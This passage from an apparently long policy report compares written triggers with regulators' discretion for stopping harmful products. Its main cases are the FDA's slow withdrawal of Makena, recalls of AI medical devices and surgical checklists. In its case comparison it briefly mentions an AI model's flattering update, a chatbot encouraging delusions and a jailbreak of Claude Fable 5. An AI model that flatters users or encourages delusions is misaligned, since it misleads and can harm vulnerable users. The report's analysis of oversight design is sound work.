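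If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval through an expedited procedure. The agency's drug centre (CDER) called withdrawal the "well-known consequence" of a failed trial in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), which it prepared for a hearing. But Witten (2023) pointed out in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* that the law provides only that the FDA "may" withdraw the drug. The company and the FDA agree in advance on what would trigger withdrawal, but the FDA decides whether to act. Bank supervisors have less choice once a bank's capital falls below a threshold.

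### Makena's two trials

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely without a known medical reason. The agency relied on a single trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those given Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo.

There were already reasons to doubt Makena's benefit. The trial's planners had expected about 37% of untreated women to give birth early, and the women on Makena did no better than that. The trial also measured the length of pregnancy, although the drug was meant to produce healthier babies. In 2006 an advisory panel had voted 16 to 5 that preventing births before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring newborns' health. The FDA changed its position after new research found that babies born only a few weeks early were at greater risk than babies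 born at term.

The confirmatory trial was nearly four times as large, with 1,708 women in nine countries.

| Outcome | First trial, Makena | First trial, placebo | Second trial, Makena | Second trial, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

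None of the differences in the second trial was statistically significant, nor was the difference in newborns' health in the first. The second trial could not rule out a small effect. For births before 37 weeks, its results were compatible with anything from a 12% reduction in risk to a 28% increase. But even a 12% reduction would be far smaller than the 32% reduction in the first trial.

The trial took nine years, partly because the FDA had already approved the drug. American women became harder to recruit once they could get Makena from a doctor without the risk of receiving a placebo. Makena's maker turned to other countries, and 61% of the participants eventually came from Russia and Ukraine. The company later cited the foreign recruitment as a reason to give the trial less weight. Meanwhile, the drug earned more than $1 billion for AMAG, which had bought it in 2014 for $675 million,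 according to *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019).

### The 1,490 days after the result

AMAG announced the failure on 8 March 2019 (Wayne State University, *Chair highlights press release of AMAG PHARMACEUTICALS Announcement of TOP-LINE Results*, 2019). The FDA issued its final order on 6 April 2023.

| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the announcement to the first advisory panel | 29 October 2019 | 235 |
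| From the panel to the FDA drug centre's proposal to withdraw | 5 October 2020 | 342 |
| From the proposal to the decision to grant a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 317 |
| Preparation for the hearing | 17 October 2022 | 425 |
| From the start of the hearing to the final order | 6 April 2023 | 171 |
| Total | | 1,490 |

The FDA's drug centre took 577 of these days, nearly two-fifths of the total, to propose anything the company could contest. AMAG asked for a hearing within nine days and filed its full case within 60, including an extension. The agency took another eight months to grant the hearing. Witten, the FDA official who presided over it, describes a further year of disputes over documents, drafting questions and choosing panel members. The company's resistance made the hearing necessary, but much of the delay came from the agency's slow procedures.

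Two advisory panels voted on the evidence.

| Question | October 2019 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the second trial confirm a benefit to newborns? | No, 16–0 | No, 15–0 |
| Does all the evidence show that Makena prevents premature birth? | No, 13–3 | No, 13–1, with one abstention |
| Should the drug leave the market? | Yes, 9–7 | Yes, 14–1 |

In the narrow 2019 vote, which *Preterm births* (Mahase, 2019) called controversial, at least four members who thought the drug unproven still chose to keep it, so the disagreement was not mainly about the trial. By AMAG's account, five of the six practising obstetricians on the panel wanted the drug to stay on sale while the company gathered more data. No other approved drug was available for a serious problem that disproportionately affects Black women.

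Covis, which bought AMAG during the dispute, told the second panel that the new trial had enrolled women at lower risk. Covis had found a group of 87 higher-risk women in that trial who seemed to benefit, and it offered to restrict the drug to such women while it ran another study. FDA staff replied that Covis had defined the group after seeing the results, and that neither trial showed Makena helping any kind of woman more than others. Analysts who divide a large trial in enough ways will usually find some small group that did well by chance.

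Covis also argued that a new trial would be easier if Makena stayed on the market. The panel's patient representative doubted this, saying that if a trial might give her a placebo while the drug was on sale, "I would find a way to get it". The FDA estimated that a new trial would take at least ten more years. By then, Makena would have been on sale for two decades without confirmation that it helped babies.

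Several panel members stressed that the trials had not proved Makena useless. One said they were back where they had been "before anything was studied". Under the FDA's rules, the lack of a demonstrated benefit was enough for withdrawal, because nothing justified the drug's risks, which included blood clots. The agency therefore gave little weight to C, the harm from stopping, unless Covis could show that patients would lose something. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, supervisors felt they had to prove their case before acting.

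### A formal order instead of a promise

In March 2023 Covis told the FDA that it would withdraw Makena voluntarily but asked for time to wind down sales, according to BioPharma Dive. Covis wanted women to finish their course of injections and pharmacies to use up their stock. The FDA had already rejected a similar offer in 2022, BioWorld reports.

FDA staff preferred a formal order because Covis had offered to leave the market only "at some point in the future", according to *Makena*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet. An order would also remove the generic versions at the same time. The agency's commissioner and chief scientist agreed and refused to delay the order. They wrote that there was too little evidence of effectiveness "to balance any level of risk", as BioPharma Dive reported.

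The order immediately made it illegal to ship Makena or its generics between states, but the FDA had less control over individual doctors, and some use of the drug could continue. According to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*, doctors might still give patients what was already in their offices and pharmacies. Pharmacies that mix drugs to order could also keep making injections with the same active ingredient, under certain conditions.

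### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed accelerated approval on 29 December 2022. The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already started the withdrawal. The reform made three main changes:

- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, under the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*.
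- Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, as AIS Health's *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It* explains.
- The FDA follows a defined procedure for withdrawal. It must explain its proposal, offer the company a meeting, allow a written appeal and respond to public comments. The company can also ask for an advisory panel if the FDA has not already consulted one on the issues.

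The first change would not have helped with Makena, because its confirmatory trial had begun more than a year before approval. Frequent reports might have drawn attention to the slow recruitment. The new procedure could have saved the most time, but AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* notes that Congress set no deadlines for it.

The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It took seven months to get from the drug centre's proposal to the final order in February 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures*. The same steps took 30 months for Makena. Peter Marks, who made the final decision, told Pink Sheet that clear expectations, a known decision-maker and not having to prepare for another hearing had helped.

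Pepaxto is only one case, and an easier one because the company had less to gain from delay. It was no longer selling the drug in the United States by the time of the order, according to Healthcare Purchasing News. The seven months also exclude earlier negotiations. Endpoints News' *FDA formally pulls Oncopeptides' cancer drug after prolonged back-and-forth* reports that the FDA had asked the company to withdraw Pepaxto more than a year before the order.

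Faster withdrawals do not help much if the confirmatory trials are late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined drugs approved on the basis of trials with no comparison group. Of the 67 in the United States still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials. Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (September 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval were behind schedule or overdue.

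### Most makers leave without a contested order

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) covers all 278 accelerated approvals in the programme's first 29 years. By the end of 2021, trials had confirmed a benefit for 139, another 107 were still awaiting confirmation, and 32 (about 12%) had been withdrawn.

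| Year of approval | Approvals | Withdrawals by the end of 2021 | Median time from approval to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 6 | 10.4 years |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 12 | 9.7 years |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 14 | 3.5 years |

The researchers, who worked for the drug company Amgen, called the recent figure a significant improvement. Some of the improvement is illusory because the figure for the last decade includes only the quicker withdrawals. A drug approved in 2016, for example, could not have taken ten years to withdraw by 2021. The median will rise if some of the 102 drugs from that decade that were still awaiting confirmation eventually fail.

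Cancer drugs account for most recent accelerated approvals, and a drug can have a separate approval for each kind of cancer it treats. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 31 had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.83 years. Withdrawing one use can leave a drug's other uses in place. The FDA withdrew Zepzelca for one group of lung cancer patients in September 2026, after a trial failed to show that the drug helped them live longer. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that it remains approved as a maintenance treatment.

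Very few companies have contested a withdrawal until the FDA issued an order. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, counted three such cases by February 2024: Avastin in 2011, Makena in 2023 and Pepaxto in 2024. Only Avastin's came before the end of 2021, so if the two counts are comparable, the makers accepted the other 31 of the 32 withdrawals in Beakes-Read and colleagues' study.

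FDA pressure may not have caused all 31 withdrawals. Some companies never finished their trials, as Brennan notes of the fertility drug Luveris, and may have decided that a small market was not worth the expense. The evidence of pressure is stronger for what the FDA's cancer specialists call "dangling" approvals, where a trial has failed to confirm a benefit but the drug is still on sale. Companies gave up four of these in 2020 and 2021 after discussions with the FDA. In April 2021, the agency held a public panel on six others, and companies then gave up four of those. It cancelled another panel later that year because the company gave up the approval first. At least nine approvals therefore ended without a contested order in about two years.

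The threat of formal withdrawal probably helped produce these settlements. A company that refuses to withdraw voluntarily may face a public hearing about its failed trial and still lose. The EU's structured dialogue with AI developers could work similarly. But a company's willingness to settle also depends on how much it can earn by holding out.

*Illustration 7 (invented numbers).* A drug that failed its trial still earns its maker 60 million a year in profit. Contesting the withdrawal of its approval costs the company 20 million, and the company expects to lose.

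If the process takes 30 months: 60 × 30 ÷ 12 − 20 = a gain of 130 million

If it takes 7 months: 60 × 7 ÷ 12 − 20 = a gain of 15 million

The company might give up 15 million to keep the FDA's goodwill for its next drug, but it would be much less likely to give up 130 million. A faster formal procedure can therefore lead to more voluntary withdrawals, even if the FDA rarely uses it. A regulator of AI models would have the same reason to make its final procedure quick, since a popular model can earn far more than 60 million a year while its developer appeals.

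### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA also regulates AI that helps doctors read scans or monitor patients. Nearly all of these products reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to test the device on patients first, or run the later trial that accelerated approval requires.

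*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

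As with Tesla's 2023 recall, the remedy is often a correction, such as a repair or a software update, and hospitals can often keep using the device. The 60 products involved in the 182 recalls therefore did not necessarily leave the market. Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves, so here too the FDA seldom has to use its formal powers. Corrections can be slow. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

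Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summaries mentioned any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their past records. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of otherwise similar devices without it would. The plausible range for the odds was wide, from 1.6 to 4.7 times as high.

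Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell more units and be better at noticing faults, in which case more recalls would partly reflect better detection.

The link with validation has some independent support. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), a study of 903 devices, also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing. But neither study shows that validation would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both test more and build better products. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers. Lee and colleagues also count one fault that affects several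 devices as several recalls, and leave out software updates that nobody labelled a recall.

Lee and colleagues propose either requiring tests on patients before clearance or making clearance expire unless the company produces confirming evidence. Makena stayed approved until the FDA had completed every step of the withdrawal process. With an expiry date, the company would instead need a new decision to keep its product on the market, so it would lose money by delaying. But good products can have late trials. Of the 30 drugs that had waited longest for confirmation in Beakes-Read and colleagues' study, 12 were on schedule only because the FDA had agreed to new dates, in three cases because of the COVID-19 pandemic. A strict expiry date could have taken those drugs away from patients, but if the regulator could extend the date, it could again put off the decision.

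## Comparing the cases: do formal arrangements do better than informal discipline?

A formal arrangement sets out what will trigger action, who will decide and what the consequence will be before there is evidence of harm. Informal discipline relies on judgement, habit, reputation or pressure. The table compares the nine cases and counts the days from the first clear evidence to the first consequence. The financing row covers the World Bank's loan to Tanzania because none of the published conditions on OpenAI's funding concerned harm.

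| Case | Evidence | Trigger written beforehand? | Legal authority | Operational control | Enforcement | Days to consequence | Return condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise left this out of its account | Broad grounds, no threshold | California DMV | Cruise | Police could impound cars | 22 | Satisfy the DMV |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users' examples of flattery | No | OpenAI | OpenAI | None needed | 3 | None |
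| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Broad grounds, no threshold | Commerce Department, though disputed | Anthropic | Threat of penalties | 1 | None at first, then a new safeguard and four commitments |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Signs of Critical hacking ability, and security incidents | For capabilities, yes. For incidents, no | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mostly its own management | 1 for the limits on Astra, 5 for the September pause | OpenAI's own judgement |
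| EU AI Act, 2026 | Hacking incidents that summer | For reporting, yes. For recall, no | European Commission | Model providers | Fines | No restriction in the first 126 | None |
| US federal agencies, 2026 | A missing safeguard | Yes | Each agency | Each agency | No penalty | Unknown | Put the safeguard in place |
| World Bank loan, 2024 | Residents' complaints | Yes | World Bank, over payments | Tanzania's government | Withheld payments | 303 | The Bank is "confident" in compliance |
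| US banks | Capital below a set ratio | Yes | Bank supervisors | The bank, until closure | Closure | Up to 90 for the weakest banks, with exceptions | Restore capital to the adequate level |
| Makena | A failed trial | Yes, but the FDA could choose not to act | FDA | The manufacturer | Ban on interstate shipment | 1,490 | Unknown |

### Speed, accuracy and durability

The fastest corrections had no written threshold or only a partial one. OpenAI began undoing the flattering update within three days and restricted Astra within one, and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline the day after Amazon's call. The slowest corrections, those for Makena and the World Bank loan, had written terms. This is partly because OpenAI was correcting its own models on its own servers and had nobody to persuade, whereas Makena's maker had a right to a hearing. But a more formal procedure can also be faster.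 The FDA withdrew Pepaxto much faster than Makena once Congress had specified the steps.

The number of days also depends on where the count starts. OpenAI's three days apply only to the April update. Its executives received worrying emails about ChatGPT in March 2025, and the company did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until the following February, about 11 months later. OpenAI was equally free to act on both problems, but the flattery was public, embarrassing and easy to fix. Bank supervisors could also be slow when they had discretion. Silicon Valley Bank closed while they were still drafting an enforcement agreement.

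The speed of a stop is a poor guide to whether it was correct. The Fable 5 order was among the fastest and, on the public evidence, the most likely to have been mistaken. Makena's withdrawal was the slowest, and the second advisory panel supported it almost unanimously.

Only the bank thresholds have been used often enough to estimate a rough error rate. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 270 banks failed after crossing a threshold and 25 failed without crossing one, so about 92% of the banks that failed had crossed a threshold first (270 ÷ 295). Of the 569 banks that crossed a threshold, 30 were open and healthy at the end of that period, and some of those may have recovered because supervisors stepped in. Few of the crossings look like false alarms, but most came too late to prevent large losses.

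Formal withdrawals can last longer than informal ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, but every paying user had it back five days later. The FDA's order on Makena removed the generic versions as well, and the company could not reverse it. But a written rule gives little lasting protection if the company it binds can rewrite it alone. Anthropic had put its commitment to pause training in writing, and it replaced the commitment when the disadvantages of keeping it became clear.

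Most of the return conditions also depended on judgment, and only the banks had to reach a specific number. California's DMV said it would restore Cruise's permits only once the company had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction" (quoted in GM Authority, 2023). The World Bank and OpenAI both said they would wait until they were "confident".

### Why counting the cases is not enough

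These nine cases are well documented because a regulator, a court or a journalist took an interest, which usually happens after a dispute or a public failure, so they are not a random sample. They also differ in so many ways, from the industry to the cost of stopping, that comparing any two of them cannot isolate the effect of a written rule.

A table of famous corrections tends to leave out cases where someone prevented the problem. A bank that holds extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds never appears among the 569, and an engineer who fixes a fault before launch rarely publishes a post-mortem. The table also leaves out cases where nobody acted on the evidence, because there is no consequence and no number of days to record. In most of the AI incidents that Perez classified, nothing stopped the system. The table therefore shows informal discipline mostly when it produced a result.

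Governments and companies also tend to write formal rules where the danger is already high, which can make the rules look worse than they are.

In Illustration 8, which uses invented numbers, a formal rule halves the chance of serious harm in every kind of deployment. Regulators apply it to 80 of 100 high-risk deployments but only 20 of 100 low-risk ones.

| Deployments | With a rule | Serious harm | Without a rule | Serious harm |
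|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Low risk | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Total | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The deployments with a rule do slightly worse overall, although the rule works well in both groups. The bias can also favor the rules, because if unusually careful companies write the most rules, their care will make the rules look more effective than they are.

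### Surgical checklists as a closer test

A fairer comparison would introduce the same written rule in many similar places and measure what changed. Surgery comes closest to this. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist requires the operating team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms aloud, for example, who the patient is and which operation is planned. Evidence from surgery can help show whether a compulsory written routine improves on professional habit, but not whether a trigger would stop a harmful AI system, because a checklist does not withdraw anyone's permission.

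*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examines what happened after the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without a control group.

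| | Eight-hospital study, 2009 | Ontario study, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Eight, each in a different country | 101 in one province |
| Support for staff | A local leader, training materials and a visit from the researchers | Education at most hospitals, but no compulsory team training |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
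| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The fall in deaths was statistically significant in the eight hospitals but not in Ontario. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. An effect as large as the one in 2009 is therefore very unlikely, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible. If the checklist caused the observed fall, it prevented about 64 deaths in 106,370 procedures.

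The two studies conflict less if we compare only rich countries. At the 2009 study's four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The clearest improvement was at the poorer sites, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. Several checks on the list were already standard practice in Ontario, so the list could add less there.

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, objected that the Ontario study was too small and too early. He pointed out that about a fifth of the procedures were eye operations, in which almost nobody dies, and that the study measured results only a few months after each hospital began using the list. At American veterans' hospitals, deaths had started to fall only after three months of a similar programme. His main complaint was that nobody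 had measured whether Ontario's surgical teams really used the list. By the hospitals' own figures, they used it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

Interviews with surgical staff give good reason to distrust such figures. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said nurses tended to tick it because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Most people the researchers invited did not take part, so the interviews cannot establish how common this was.

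A video study gives a more exact comparison, though from a single operating room in Copenhagen. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 45 operations and found that teams had covered 47% of the items on average, while the hospital's records showed 89%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some checks silently. But the staff knew a camera was running, which might have made them more careful than usual.

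*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) was the Ontario researchers' reply to their critics. They complained that almost everyone had blamed poor implementation and few had considered that the checklist might do less than its supporters claimed. Before-and-after studies often exaggerate benefits, yet critics had accepted that design when it showed a large benefit. Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist earlier, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than later adopters, which is some evidence against the idea that reluctance was the problem.

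*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues) is a 2019 debate between researchers on both sides of the question. Haynes and Gawande cited Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a compulsory programme with extensive support for staff, while patients who had no operation saw no similar improvement. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths had not fallen across South Carolina as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that the checklist's effect may be impossible to separate from that of the training around it.

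Randomised trials would help to resolve this, but Urbach and Dimick could find only one of the surgical checklist, and it covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. There is more evidence on a similar checklist for childbirth. Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist*, pooled three randomised trials in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, covering 169,511 births. Staff in facilities with the checklist carried out 3.6 more of 15 recommended practices per birth, but death rates did not differ overall. In the months when researchers were observing births, stillbirths were lower by 9.8 per 1,000 in the facilities with the checklist. Researchers observed both groups, so their presence alone does not explain the difference. A checklist may save lives mainly when somebody is watching how staff use it,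 although the stillbirth result comes from only part of the data and could partly be chance.

Surgical safety checklists probably help when staff use them properly, but a reporting requirement does not ensure that they do. Only 38% of the 300 studies in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) described how staff completed the list. Similarly, Veterans Affairs filled in every compliance field for its high-impact uses of AI, but outsiders cannot tell from the inventory whether the entries are accurate.

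### The argument for fixed triggers

People who write a rule in advance do not know which company it will hurt or how popular the product will be. By the time evidence arrives, somebody has customers, revenue or a reputation to protect. OpenAI overrode its testers' unease about the April update, and supervisors hesitated to overturn Silicon Valley Bank's recent satisfactory rating. A fixed trigger makes such pressure easier to resist, as the 90-day deadline did for officials closing local banks. It also lets companies know what to expect, which may help explain why so few drug makers forced a contested order.

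Defenders of discretion can reply that an official who cannot ignore a trigger may instead decide that nothing has set it off. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did this when the bank failed liquidity tests, and federal agencies reclassified some AI uses. This is a serious objection, but forcing officials to reclassify a problem still has some value because it leaves a record, which a private decision to wait does not. Brookings, for example, could count the federal AI uses that had lost their high-risk label.

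Fixed triggers are less dependable at preventing delay. The FDA's drug centre took more than a year and a half to propose withdrawing Makena after the drug's trial failed. A trigger starts the process, but it saves little time unless the later steps also have deadlines. The bank law sets a deadline for closing the weakest banks, but the drug law has none for the steps that follow its trigger.

### The argument for discretion

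People bound by a written trigger can learn to manipulate what it measures. Silicon Valley Bank did so with its own interest-rate limit, and hospital staff ticked boxes for checks they had not done. The trigger may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's framework, for example, did not cover a chatbot that encouraged delusions. Or it may respond too late, as capital ratios did in 2008. Officials with discretion can act on faults that rule-writers did not foresee. California's DMV acted after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, although the state had no rule about that.

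Supporters of fixed triggers answer that these are faults of particular triggers, which better design could reduce. For example, a regulator could use several indicators at once, or have independent staff check a random sample of decisions. Supporters also argue that officials with discretion were late in the same cases. Most of the banks that failed in the crisis had been on the supervisors' watch list, often for more than a year, but many faced no enforcement action until their last months.

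The supervisors could reply that many troubled banks survive. This justifies caution about closing them, but it is a weaker excuse for not imposing milder limits.

### Are the two better together?

A system can combine rules with judgement in two opposite ways, by letting officials act before the trigger is met or by letting them overrule it after it is met. Many people would answer that a good system needs both, but this is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which combination they mean.

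*Illustration 9 (invented numbers).* A fixed trigger would stop 60% of harmful deployments and 5% of acceptable ones. Officials using their own judgement would stop 50% and 5% respectively, and their errors are unrelated to the trigger's.

| Arrangement | Harmful deployments stopped | Acceptable deployments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 60% | 5% |
| Judgement alone | 50% | 5% |
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |
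| Both must agree | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

Combining a trigger with officials' judgment stops more harmful deployments than either would alone if either is enough to stop one, but fewer if both must agree. Accelerated approval of drugs is close to requiring both, because the trial has to fail and the FDA then has to decide to act. The federal rules on AI also move towards requiring both whenever an agency waives a safeguard or reclassifies a use. US bank law, as written, makes either enough, since supervisors may step in early and must step in once capital falls far enough.

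The 80% figure holds only if officials keep using their own judgement. If they wait for the trigger, the combination stops only the 60% that the trigger would stop alone. Many bank supervisors seem to have come close to doing this in 2008, though the crisis also moved faster than they expected. OpenAI's management did better in 2026, when it paused training after security incidents that its framework did not list as triggers.

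Some evidence directly supports combining formal arrangements with informal discipline. Drug companies gave up several approvals after informal discussions with the FDA, knowing that it could start a formal withdrawal. Scotland's checklist programme, which was compulsory and gave staff a lot of help, had much better results than Ontario's. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), the former surgeon and prominent patient safety researcher described a similar mixture in a Michigan project to prevent hospital infections. Each hospital had to submit data and a written commitment from its chief executive, but staff also trained for five months before they began.

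None of these examples shows what would have happened with one half removed. The drug companies might have left anyway because sales were poor. South Carolina's hospitals also reported fewer deaths with training but no mandate, so training may explain most of Scotland's success. Leape, who admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists, thought Ontario had failed because it lacked help and training.

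The evidence therefore moderately supports a narrower claim, that a fixed trigger works better as a minimum, with officials free to act sooner, than as a recommendation they can quietly set aside. The FDIC's 2023 rule is a compromise that lets examiners decide against enforcement if they justify it in writing. The main drawback of letting either the trigger or officials' judgment stop a deployment is more false stops, which nearly double in the illustration. A regulator can tolerate more of them if its first step is mild.
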